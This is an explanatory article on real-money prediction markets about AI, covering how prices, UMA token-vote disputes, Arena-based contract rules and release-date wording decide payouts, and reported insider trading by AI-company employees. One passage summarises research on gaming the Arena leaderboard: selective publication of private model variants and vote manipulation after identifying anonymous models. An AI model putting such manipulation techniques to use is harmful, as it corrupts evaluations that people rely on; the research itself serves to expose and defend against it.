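# Resolution disputes and insider trading in real-money prediction markets on AI

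## How AI prediction markets set prices and decide who is paid

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Each contract pays $1 if the final ruling, called the resolution, is that a stated event happened, and nothing otherwise. Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, and Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, both take real-money bets on AI, such as which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month or whether a named model will be publicly available by a given date. Journalists and forecasters quote the prices as probabilities, but two problems affect how far they can be read that way. A contract may pay out on something other than what its readers have in mind, and some traders may already know the answer because they work at the company concerned.

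Polymarket listed a question on which company would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026. By May, Polymarket Explorer's data page on the question, *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, showed about $5 million of trading by 7,380 traders. Each listed company had its own contract. The rules named Arena as the resolution source, meaning the page, body or kind of reporting that decides the outcome. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena) is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The company that owned the top-ranked model there at noon Eastern time on 30 June would win.

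Suppose a trader pays 61 cents each (an invented price) for 100 "Yes" contracts on Google. Another trader takes the other side of the bet by paying 39 cents each for "No", and the two stakes make up the $100 that one of them will collect. Polymarket neither sets the price nor takes a side. If the price rises to 75 cents in mid-June, the first trader can sell for a $14 profit. After noon on 30 June, someone must check the leaderboard and formally propose an answer. If nobody objects, usually within two hours, trading stops and each winning contract becomes worth $1. If she still holds her contracts, she has then made $39 or lost $61, before fees.

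### What a price of 61 cents means

If a contract has probability q of paying $1, buying it at 61 cents gains 39 cents with probability q and loses 61 cents with probability 1 − q, so the average profit in dollars is 0.39q − 0.61(1 − q) = q − 0.61. Traders who think q is above 0.61 expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up, while those who think it is lower sell, which pushes the price down. The price settles when neither side has more money it wants to stake, which is why people read 61 cents as a 61% chance.

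Treating a contract's price as a probability assumes that well-informed people have money and are willing to risk it. It also assumes that they trade for profit, since someone who buys as insurance or out of loyalty to a company will move the price for other reasons. Fees and the cost of waiting for payment must also be small. At 4% annual interest, a certain dollar six months away is worth about 98 cents today, so a contract that is certain to pay $1 then can trade at 98 cents.

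Disagreement among traders also makes a price a less reliable guide to their average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed this in 2006 for a simple case, in which traders have equal budgets and each stakes everything on the side that looks profitable. At a price of 61 cents, 61% of them must then believe that the chance is above 61%, because only that split makes the number of "Yes" contracts equal the number of "No" contracts. The price doesn't show how far above or below 61% each trader's belief is, so the average could be anywhere from about 37% to about 85%. Real traders rarely stake everything, so the true range is probably narrower, but a price is still not a direct measure of average belief.

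Even if all these assumptions hold, the price tracks the chance of being paid, and the chance of the event is a different number:

P(paid) = P(event) × P(paid | event) + P(no event) × P(paid | no event)

The upright bar means "given that", and "event" stands for whatever the reader wanted to know. In an invented example, the event has a 70% chance of happening. If it happens, the contract pays with probability 0.85, because the wording may not cover it or the ruling may be wrong. If it does not happen, the contract still pays with probability 0.05. Then P(paid) is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.595 + 0.015 = 0.61. A reader who takes the 61-cent price as the chance of the event is nine percentage points too low, although no trader has made a mistake. The reader cannot correct for this from the price alone, because if the 0.85 were 0.95, the same price would imply a 62% chance.

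### From proposal to token vote

The terms P(paid | event) and P(paid | no event) depend partly on the contract's wording and partly on who rules on the outcome. Polymarket's international exchange, where most of its trading takes place, uses the UMA oracle, a system in which holders of the UMA cryptocurrency vote on contested outcomes. Most contracts resolve without a vote.

Settlement starts when a proposer names the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. The proposer gets the bond back with a reward if the proposal stands, and forfeits it if the answer was wrong or premature. Polymarket tells users in its documentation that anyone can propose, but UMA's documentation describes a whitelist of addresses with the right to propose. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires an address to have at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. Risk Labs, the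 organisation that develops UMA, keeps the list and can depart from these criteria. Newcomers build a record on requests that the whitelist does not cover. Enforcement began in September 2025, and UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* reports that disputes fell by 68% in the first month, though one month is a short period for judging the change.

A challenge window follows, during which anyone, whitelisted or not, may dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. The window lasts at least two hours by default, though UMA allows as little as 15 minutes for something like a sports score. Risk Labs uses software to flag doubtful proposals and keep their windows open until its staff decide to close them.

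The first dispute cancels the proposal and opens a new request under the same rules, without a vote, so that one careless proposer or mischievous challenger cannot hold up the resolution. If someone disputes the new proposal too, the question goes to the token holders. They debate it for 24 to 48 hours on Discord, a chat platform, and then vote for about two days. A fully contested resolution therefore takes four to six days, during which trading continues.

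Each token carries one vote. Devor (2026) explained in the Barron's article *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* that voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. The design borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people trying to match one another's choices without conferring tend to settle on whatever answer stands out, which he called a focal point. If the truth stands out, voters who only want to keep their stake will vote for it.

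A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026) challenges that premise. It argues that when the right answer is obvious, the parties would settle to avoid the cost of a dispute, so the cases that reach adjudication are often the ones with no focal point. The objection is a good one, but it applies only loosely to Polymarket, where thousands of anonymous traders have no way to settle with each other. A $750 bond is also cheap for anyone with a large losing position, so some clear cases will reach a vote as well.

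### A sale that happened and a contract that paid "No"

In the spring of 2026, traders on Polymarket were betting on whether Strategy, a company formerly called MicroStrategy that holds a large stock of bitcoin, would sell any of it by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June. Proposers twice put forward "No" as the outcome, and challengers disputed it both times.

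In Polymarket's market on a Strategy bitcoin sale, holders of "Yes" argued that the sale counted because it happened before the deadline. The other side replied that nobody could confirm the sale until the deadline had passed. On 1 June Polymarket added a note to the rules: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." About 98.6% of the voting power then went to "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

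While the vote was pending, "Yes" traded at about 12 cents, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026). By then every trader could read the filing, so P(event) was close to 1, and the price was almost entirely an estimate of P(paid | event).

There is a case for "No", because a contract has to close at some point and a deadline for evidence makes that possible. But a company that sells on the last afternoon can hardly publish its filing before midnight, and traders could not tell from the contract's title that the timing of the filing mattered.

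The 98.6% is also weaker evidence than it looks. One trader, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued that the voters had no real choice, because they must follow the rules as Polymarket writes them and Polymarket had just written the answer into the rules. This fits a dispute that Devor followed over whether Donald Trump had spoken to Xi Jinping in March 2026. A voter with about a tenth of the votes announced support for "Yes", and the price rose to 96.5 cents. Polymarket then published a clarification that pointed to "No", dozens of voters switched, and "No" won. Polymarket cannot formally overrule a UMA vote, and its documentation forbids clarifications that change the basic intent of a question, but in these two cases its clarification came close to deciding the outcome.

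### How common disputes are, and who votes on them

Polymarket told Devor that 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote over the previous twelve months. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026), an independent study of Polymarket's records up to late October 2025, found 558 disputed events among 140,582, or 0.4%. This share is higher partly because it includes disputes that ended before a vote.

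The problem looks larger when measured by money. About $972 million had changed hands in the disputed events. That sum is trading volume, so it counts a dollar again each time it moves and does not show how much went to the wrong side. More than $200 million of it came from a single question, on whether the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. Larger disputes have followed. In June 2026, traders fought over whether an interim agreement with Iran met a contract's requirement of "permanent" peace. Dina (2026) put that contract at $345 million in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

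Wen and colleagues then tested whether language models would reach the same outcomes as UMA on the 259 disputed events that had a final resolution. They gave five models the rules and web search, and told them to use only information from before the decision. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's outcome in 89.6% of cases, with Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 close behind. GPT-4o matched it in 78% and its search version in 71%.

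So an outsider with web access can usually predict the ruling, which counts against the idea that most disputes have no natural answer. But events needed only one dispute to enter the sample, so some may have settled on the second proposal without a vote. Wen and colleagues also don't report how well always answering "No" would have scored. Nor does agreement with UMA show that an answer is right. In the Strategy case, a model that read Polymarket's note would have matched UMA's ruling by following the note.

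Models did badly at predicting from the rules alone whether a dispute would arise, a task that would be more useful to traders. The best of four models scored 57%, where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from messy events and conflicting reports, and that the wording of the rules is not decisive. That may go too far, since a model can miss a loophole that a trader with money at stake will find.

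In May 2026 two Wall Street Journal reporters looked at the voters themselves. Osipovich and Kessler (2026), in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, noted that nothing stops token holders from voting on contracts in which they have a stake. Their figures, as relayed by Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, are these:

- In most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.
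- At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts.
- In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome.
- More than 1,150 Polymarket contracts had gone to dispute since January, already more than in all of 2025.

Devor's separate analysis for Barron's examined a random sample of 50 contracts settled by UMA votes and found that 36 had voters with live bets on the result. Every one of those voters sided with their own bet. The difference between 36 in 50 and one in five may come from how each newsroom linked wallets to trading accounts. Both methods can miss a voter who bets from an unconnected wallet. Voting in line with one's bet is weak evidence of bad faith, because people also bet on what they believe.

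UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur told Barron's that the conflicted votes were "meaningless to the final resolution", since the outcomes would have been the same without them. Polymarket replied that voters who get it wrong lose part of their stake, but "wrong" means being in the minority, so the penalty does not affect a group that holds the majority. By Devor's figures, all UMA tokens were worth about $46 million in May, so half were worth about $23 million on paper. Buying that many would drive the price up, and an openly false ruling would probably destroy the tokens' value, so an attack would be more expensive than that figure suggests. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and promised fixes, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. In July, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) described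 a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

### When the exchange or its staff decide

Kalshi rules on its own contracts without a vote, under a rulebook filed with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. Polymarket says its newer US platform does not use UMA either.

A dispute over the Super Bowl halftime show in February 2026 shows how Kalshi settles a market when the outcome is ambiguous. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage without a microphone, and traders had staked millions on whether she would "perform". Polymarket paid "Yes" on its version. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, but it was unclear whether she had sung, so the exchange used a clause that gives it sole discretion over ambiguities. According to the law firm Steptoe, it froze trading and settled at the last price, 26 cents for "Yes" and 74 cents for "No".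 One trader complained to the CFTC, which stressed that the exchanges' rulebooks are their own. Regulation in this case gave traders a named company to complain about but no appeal on the facts. The 26-cent payout also broke the rule that a contract pays either a dollar or nothing, which is the basis for reading prices as probabilities.

Metaculus, a forecasting site that also carries many questions on AI, avoids most of this because nobody stakes money. Forecasters enter probabilities, and the site combines them into one figure and later scores each person for accuracy. Its staff resolve the questions and can annul a badly framed one, which then doesn't count toward the scores. An exchange that holds both sides' money can't drop a bad question as easily, because it still has to decide who gets the money.

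## When the leaderboard or the wording of a release decides the payout

A contract on the top AI model should leave less to argue about than one on a bitcoin sale, because its rules specify which web page to check and at what minute. But the page measures something narrower than most readers mean by "best AI model", and Polymarket has several times changed how it reads the page.

### From votes to ranks

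Arena turns its users' votes into a score for each model, choosing the scores so that the gaps between them fit the results of all the head-to-head contests as closely as possible. The method, called a Bradley–Terry model, assumes (leaving draws aside) that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model 100 points ahead of another should therefore win 64% of their contests, and a model 9 points ahead should win 51.3%.

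Each score comes from a sample of votes, so it has a margin of error. Arena has long used a ranking called Rank (UB) that allows for this. A model's rank is one plus the number of clearly better models, meaning those whose score range starts above the top of that model's range. If two leaders' ranges overlap and no other model is clearly better than either, both rank first.

Voters also tend to prefer long answers with headings, bold text and lists. Style control estimates how many votes these features win and removes that advantage from the score. It's debatable whether the adjusted ranking is better, because a longer answer may be padded or may contain more information, and the adjustment doesn't distinguish between the two.

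Polymarket runs separate contracts on the two versions under nearly identical names. For the end of June 2026, the question about the "best" model used the ranking without style control, and the one about the "top" model used the ranking with it. Only the "top" question mentioned style control in its title. It was also much smaller, with 1,747 traders and about $1 million in volume, according to Struct's *Which company has top AI model end of June? (Style Control On)*.

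### GPT-5 in first and second place

The two versions disagreed in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Traders had traded $7.5 million on Polymarket's question about which company would have the best model at the end of that month. Under the rule reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the company with the highest score with style control off would win. On launch day, OpenAI's price fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *GPT-5*, cited the fall as a sign of how far the company's reputation had dropped.

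The blog post *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5* interpreted the same price as a bet that Google would launch Gemini 3 before the end of August. Commenters on the forum Hacker News attributed the price to Google's existing lead on the ranking that the contract used, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1471 points and GPT-5 had 1462. Google only had to keep that lead for three weeks. The blogger then updated the post.

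Meanwhile CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that GPT-5 had taken first place on Arena in every category. That fits the leaderboard with style control on, which Arena shows by default. So GPT-5 was first or second depending on that setting, which neither Marcus nor CSET mentioned.

Marcus was partly right, because traders had expected GPT-5 to lead the unadjusted ranking and it didn't. But the result was far from a collapse, since a 9-point gap means GPT-5 would lose about 51.3% of its contests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google still led at the end of the month, and OpenAI's contract paid nothing, as Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* records.

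The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), in *12 July 2026*, described the leading labs as overtaking each other every month or two, with none able to hold a lead. When the race is this close, the price of an all-or-nothing contract can move by 60 cents on a difference that most users would never notice.

### Breaking a tie

In 2025, Polymarket's company contracts resolved to the company with the highest score and broke ties alphabetically by name. The tie rule existed by January 2025, when Mousterou (2025) pointed it out on the AI platform Hugging Face. In a tie, it favors Anthropic over Google, Google over OpenAI, and all three over xAI.

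In 2026 Polymarket began ordering models by rank, then by score, including undisplayed decimals, and then alphabetically. It made the change piecemeal. The rule quoted in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17? (Style Control Off)* still put score first, while the rule in Orrery's *Will any other model be the best AI model on May 1, 2026?*, two weeks later, put rank first. Accrue's *Will Company F have the best AI model at the end of June 2026* shows that even within the June company question, a placeholder contract for an unnamed entrant still had the old wording.

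Suppose xAI's best model has 1492.4 points and Google's has 1491.6, and both rank first. Arena displays 1492 for each. Kalshi's contract on the top model has its own order of tie-breaks, so the same leaderboard could produce different winners:

| Contract | Order of criteria | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, August 2025 | Score, company name | Google, if the displayed score governs |
| Polymarket, June 2026 | Rank, unrounded score, company name | xAI |
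| Kalshi, top model | Rank, score, number of votes, earlier release | xAI if decimals count, otherwise the model with more votes |

Sorting by rank and then by score picks the same winner as sorting by score alone, because the model with the highest score always ranks first under Arena's method. No rival's range can lie entirely above its own. Polymarket's substantive change was to count the decimals. In the example, they represent a lead of 0.8 points, or an expected win rate of 50.1%, so the new rule makes the outcome clearer but not more meaningful.

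Kalshi also checks the table at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket at noon, so an update in between could make the exchanges pay on different models.

Contracts with the same title can also have different terms. In 2025 both Polymarket and the brokerage app Robinhood offered contracts called "Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?" A tie for the top score was enough for "Yes" on Polymarket, according to Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* Robinhood's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* required sole possession of first place. If two companies shared first place all year, Polymarket could pay "Yes" on both and Robinhood on neither. The two contracts could therefore trade at different prices without either price being wrong.

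By August 2026 Polymarket had added another exclusion. In its *Best AI model on August 31?* market, a model that Arena marks "AutoEval" can't win, whatever its displayed rank or score. The rule doesn't define the label, which suggests that the score comes from automatic judging instead of human votes. A new contract's price also deserves little weight. Before anyone had traded this one, the displayed chances of its four outcomes added up to 149%.

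These contracts also list different settings of one model as separate outcomes. In Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 7?*, traders gave Claude Opus 5 a 62% chance at its "max" effort setting and 10% at "high", or 72% for the model at either setting. Polymarket adds no names after opening the contract, so any model released later falls under "Other", which was then at 26%. If the two settings tied exactly, "high" would win because the contract breaks ties alphabetically.

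### How far Arena's scores can be trusted

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Testing many versions raises the published score even if none is better than the others. Suppose ten equally good versions get scores that vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be almost 8 points too high on average, about the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The advantage should shrink over time as votes collected after release dilute the lucky early ones. Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed the large companies' models in more contests, which gave those companies more data on what its voters like. Arena disputed parts of the analysis.

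Outsiders could also cheat by voting. Arena hides the models' names, but Huang and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time and then vote for a favourite whenever it appeared. In their simulation, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings. Min and colleagues ran simulations on Arena's past votes the same year and found that hundreds could be enough. One reason is that votes in contests between other models also shift the favourite's rank.

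Neither team found a trader doing this to win a bet, but traders have a clear incentive to try when a few points can decide a question with $5 million of trading.

Arena has responded to some of these problems. Its developers worked with Huang's team on defences against automated and malicious voting. After Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned to please voters, Arena tightened its policy on such entries. It also made style control the default in 2025, but this doesn't affect the larger Polymarket contracts, which settle with style control off.

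### What counts as a release

Release-date contracts have no table to consult, so the rules have to define the event in words. Struct's record of Polymarket's contract on GPT-5 by 15 August 2025, which had about $1 million of trading, contains these conditions:

- The general public must have access. An open beta counts, and so does a waitlist that anyone can join. A closed beta or other private access does not.
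- OpenAI must publicly announce that the model is available to the general public.
- The product must have GPT-5 in its name or be "recognized as a successor to GPT-4". GPT-4.5 doesn't count.

Struct lists OpenAI's official information as the resolution source for a version with a 10 August deadline, with a consensus of credible reporting as further verification.

The GPT-5 contract was easy to resolve because OpenAI used the expected name and gave the model to every ChatGPT user, including those on the free plan, on the day of the announcement. The same clauses could cause trouble with a less orderly launch. A company could open a waitlist to everyone and admit hardly anyone for months, and the contract would still pay "Yes". The "recognized" clause protects traders who predicted the model correctly but not its name, but it doesn't specify whose recognition counts. If the company called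 the product a side project and journalists called it the successor, traders on both sides would have evidence for their position.

The GPT-5 wording would have been harder to apply to GPT-5.6 in 2026. OpenAI at first limited that model's release at the US government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The wording treats a release to selected customers as private access, so a contract with a deadline before the wider launch would pay "No" even if the news had already reported a release. If anyone could apply to join the selected group, holders of "Yes" could argue that the application process was an open waitlist.

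Lawfare also described how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A later withdrawal would not affect a contract on whether a model becomes available *by* a date, because the release had already happened, but a contract on whether the public can use the model *on* 20 June would pay "No".

Polymarket's end-of-June check for the top-model contracts also fell during the withdrawal, one day before the models returned. The June rule required the winning model to lead Arena's table but not to be available to anyone, so a withdrawn model could have won if Arena had kept it in the table.

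Some contracts avoid having to define a release by paying out on a leaderboard score. Polymarket took bets on the score the next model in Anthropic's Claude Mythos series would have when it entered Arena's leaderboard. At one point, Struct listed a 97% chance of at least 1530 points and a 3% chance of at least 1540, which implies a 94% chance of a score in the 1530s. Such a narrow forecast suggests that traders had already seen the score or something close to it. These contracts depend on when Arena adds a model, which may not be the day the public gets it.

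### Few recorded disputes

There is little sign that traders have fought over these weaknesses in the rules. The disputes journalists have described in detail are about wars, politicians and events such as Strategy's bitcoin sale. Some of the more than 1,150 Polymarket contracts disputed in early 2026 may have concerned AI, but there seems to be no reliable account of an AI case that sets out the arguments, the ruling and the money at stake.

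One probable reason is that the outcome is usually obvious. In the contract on whether Google would have the top model at the end of 2025, Struct's copy of the rule doesn't mention style control, although 12,396 traders took part. "Yes" sold for 99.9 cents in late trades, so the omission probably made no difference, but it could have decided who got paid in a closer race.

The problem that arose with Strategy could also affect a release-date contract. A company might switch on a model at 11 p.m. on the last day and announce it the next morning. The GPT-5 rule required a public announcement but did not specify whether the announcement also had to come before the deadline.

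### Likely, but when?

Even with perfect wording, the price of a release-date contract combines the chance that the release happens at all with the chance that it happens by the deadline. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) separated the two by comparing a set of contracts on the same event with different deadlines, which they call a deadline ladder.

In a hypothetical ladder on 1 March, a contract on a model's release by 31 March trades at 30 cents, and one on its release by 30 June trades at 80 cents. These prices imply that the release will probably happen by the end of June and that, if it does, there is a 37.5% chance (0.30 / 0.80) that it comes by the end of March.

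The same prices give a rough chance of a release in the coming week. Fan and colleagues assume that an event has the same chance of happening on each day before the next deadline, if it hasn't happened yet. The chance of no release in the 30 days to 31 March is 70%, so the chance of none in seven days is 0.70^(7/30), or about 92%. The chance of a release within the week is therefore about 8%, far below either price on the page.

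Fan and colleagues examined real market prices for 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes and ceasefires, and 51 central-bank decisions with known dates. For each event, they used the most heavily traded contract that resolved to "Yes". One day before the first news report, the price was at least 50 cents for all 51 central-bank decisions but for only 56% of the geopolitical events.

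Market prices can be badly wrong about when an event will happen, as they were before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. In mid-January, the contract on a strike by the end of that month reached 78 cents, and it lost. The day before the strike, the contract with a 28 February deadline stood at 7 cents.

Fan and colleagues measured the problem across 282 ladders by scoring each forecast on the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For an event that occurs, this probability is the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that it falls in the right interval if it does. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each part gets its own score. Compared with simple reference forecasts, prices added 0.25 bits of information on whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits on when, though the margin of error for the timing figure includes zero.

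These results may not carry over to AI releases, which Fan and colleagues did not study. A company can plan a launch date much as a central bank plans a meeting, but it often keeps the date secret until shortly before. Prices are probably more accurate for publicly scheduled launches than for those that traders must infer from rumours. Without a similar study of AI contracts, it seems sensible to treat a high price for "released by June" as weak evidence about what will happen next week.

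Timing still accounted for $836 million when Fan and colleagues split traders' profits and losses in the same way, compared with $662 million for whether the event would happen. They estimated that 7% to 11% of accounts that had traded in at least ten ladders had real skill at timing, while under 2% had real skill at predicting whether the event would happen. The top 1% of accounts with timing profits took 80% of those profits.

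Yet adding the skilled accounts' recent purchases to current prices did not improve predictions of whether an event would happen within three days. Fan and colleagues therefore caution that profiting from timing is not in itself a sign that a trader knew the date in advance.

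## What is known about trading by AI-company employees

The people who know a launch date in advance include the AI company's executives, who choose it, and the engineers, marketers and lawyers who prepare for it. Outside the company, business partners often get a new model early so that their products work with it at launch, and journalists may get a briefing under embargo.

Companies test unreleased models on Arena under code names, so staff at Arena and at the model's developer may know roughly where it will rank before the public does. Trades or tips from these employees could explain why Polymarket's prices for the next Claude Mythos score were so precise.

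Inside information is probably worth most on release-date contracts, because a single company controls the outcome, though even the person who set the date can lose a bet on it if the launch is delayed. It is probably worth less on contracts about which company will have the top-scoring model at the end of the month, because a Google employee who knows the next Gemini model's score still doesn't know what OpenAI or Anthropic will release before then.

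### The employee OpenAI dismissed

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee after an internal investigation. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, had told staff that the person "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets".

The OpenAI case is the best established at an AI company, since OpenAI could check its own records and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing finding. The company did not disclose the employee's name or trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the bets were on model releases, how much money they made or whether they moved a price.

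### The Google engineer

The case against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, is still contested. US authorities arrested him in New York on 27 May 2026. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accuses him of using confidential Google data to bet on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. Prosecutors allege that he risked $2,754,092 between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million.

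The bets in those totals were on Year in Search, Google's annual list of trending searches, and not on AI. They were mainly on who would be the most-searched person of 2025. Online observers had also credited AlphaRaccoon with winning about $150,000 on the release of Gemini 3, which would have been a bet on AI, but the complaint's totals do not include it. Lee (2026), in *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info*, quoted the passages that tie both the money risked and the profit to Year in Search.

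The same passages list four large bets. The last column here is calculated from the stake and the average price, assuming that he held each contract until it paid out:

| Bet | Staked | Average price | Profit before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori will not be first | $937,688 | 85 cents | about $165,000 |
| Pope Leo XIV will not be first | $613,587 | 56 cents | about $482,000 |
| Donald Trump will not be first | $509,149 | 90 cents | about $57,000 |
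| Donald Trump will not be in the top five | $171,612 | 66 cents | about $88,000 |

These four bets make up about 81% of the money and perhaps two thirds of the profit. All four were on the side that traders already favoured, although the complaint describes his bets as being on outcomes "that the market treated as unlikely". An insider can profit from backing the favourite, because a contract that is certain to pay $1 earns 15 cents if bought at 85 cents.

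These four wins also wouldn't prove much by themselves. Only one person can come first, so the average prices implied a 69% chance (15% + 44% + 10%) that Censori, the Pope or Trump would. Someone with no inside information therefore had about a 31% chance of winning all three bets against them coming first.

His bet on the eventual winner, the singer D4vd, is harder to attribute to luck. Most traders "assigned near-zero probability" to D4vd at the time, according to the charging document quoted in OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that Spagnuolo first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar and switched after Google's internal figures changed. If so, his inside information was misleading at first, and he profited partly because he could check it again.

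The case also rests on evidence from outside the trading records. According to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), the complaint relies heavily on the order of events, alleging that Spagnuolo opened the internal data and then traded. Prosecutors also allege that he later moved about $5 million in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency to another wallet and sent funds through a service that hides their origin. The AlphaRaccoon name disappeared from the account after people online began to suspect a Google insider. No jury has heard these allegations.

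### Suspicious bets on AI launches

Some trades on AI products are suspected of being insider trades, but none has been publicly proven to be. Wired's report on the OpenAI dismissal included an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. (A wallet is a blockchain account; anyone can see its trades but not its owner's name.) The events included the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

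The most striking cluster of bets came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025, when 13 wallets with no trading history staked $309,486 on the correct outcome. That is an average of nearly $24,000 each, a lot for a first bet. The press had reported months earlier that a browser was coming, but those reports would not explain why so much new money arrived in the last two days.

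Even so, the figure covers only wallets with winning bets. If a similar number of new wallets had bet just as much on the wrong outcome, the 13 would look like one side of an ordinary disagreement. One person can also open several wallets, so the 13 might belong to 13 people acting on a rumour or to a single trader with a large budget.

The bets on GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence. A handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025, and four of them together made over $13,000 when the model appeared on 11 December, according to The Information. But on 5 December The Verge had reported that GPT-5.2 was planned for the following week, possibly as early as 9 December. Anyone who believed that report had a good reason to make the same bet.

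Another trade that Unusual Whales flagged has a similar problem. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made over $16,000, and the wallet was never used to trade again. Journalists had already reported before the bet that the board was discussing his return.

### How researchers screen wallets

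The law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir applied a more systematic screen to Polymarket in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026). They scored each wallet's trading in each market on five criteria:

- how large the bet was compared with other traders' bets in that market
- how large it was compared with the same wallet's usual bets
- how profitable it was
- how close it came to the event
- how consistently the wallet bet on one side.

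The screen flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs, with about $143 million in profits, or about $680 per pair. A pair is one wallet's activity in one market, so a wallet flagged in ten markets counts ten times, and the number of pairs is not a count of insiders. Flagged traders won roughly 70% of the time, but profitability was one of the criteria, so the screen would have selected successful traders even if nobody had inside information.

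Combining criteria helps identify insiders. A big bet may come from a rich trader, and a late bet from someone reacting to news, but a wallet that suddenly stakes ten times its usual amount just before an announcement is more unusual. Insiders are probably rare, though, so even if only a small share of other traders are wrongly flagged, they can far outnumber the insiders.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 traders are insiders. A screen for insider trading correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or 999 people. Only about 7% of the 1,079 flagged traders would be insiders. These numbers are invented, and the share would be much higher if insiders were more common or the screen made fewer mistakes. But trading data alone can't show how common insiders are or how often the screen is wrong, because nobody has a reliable list of which traders were insiders.

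Honest traders can look like insiders. AI companies leave public traces before a launch, such as a model's name in an app update or an unfamiliar model on Arena, and people who watch for these traces will trade late, heavily and on one side. A leak on a private chat server can lead a group of strangers to trade the same contract within hours. Traders can also build a perfect record by luck. If 10,000 people with no special knowledge each make five independent bets at 50 cents, about 310 of them will win all five.

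A screen will also miss careful insiders. Someone who places small bets over several weeks from an old account, and loses a few on purpose, would score low on most of the five criteria. Insiders may therefore have made more or less than the $143 million.

### Is it illegal?

Under the misappropriation theory that US prosecutors rely on, a person commits fraud by taking confidential information from someone to whom they owe a duty, such as an employer, and trading on it for personal gain. The Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 forbid such fraud in connection with swaps, a broad class of financial contracts. An engineer who bets on a launch date they learned at work could fall under the rule, but a stranger who works out the date from public code would not.

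Spagnuolo faces one count under that Act, one of wire fraud and one of money laundering, and the CFTC has brought a parallel civil case. His lawyers moved to dismiss the criminal charges on 2 September 2026. They argued that the bets were not swaps, that the trading took place outside the United States and that the data had no commercial value to Google. They did not directly deny that he had used Google's information, according to the Wired report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

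The defence argues that the bets were not swaps. The Act's definition of a swap covers a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Read broadly, this covers almost anything, and the defence says it would turn a charity raffle or a local ping-pong match into a financial instrument. Sidley also thinks the government has a harder case here than against the soldier charged over bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, because the capture could affect oil prices, while a list of popular searches mainly affects Google.

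Contracts on AI models should fit the definition more easily than contracts on celebrities, because a major release can change how much customers spend with each company and can move share prices. The fit is less obvious for a contract whose payout depends on whether a model scores 1529 or 1530 points on Arena.

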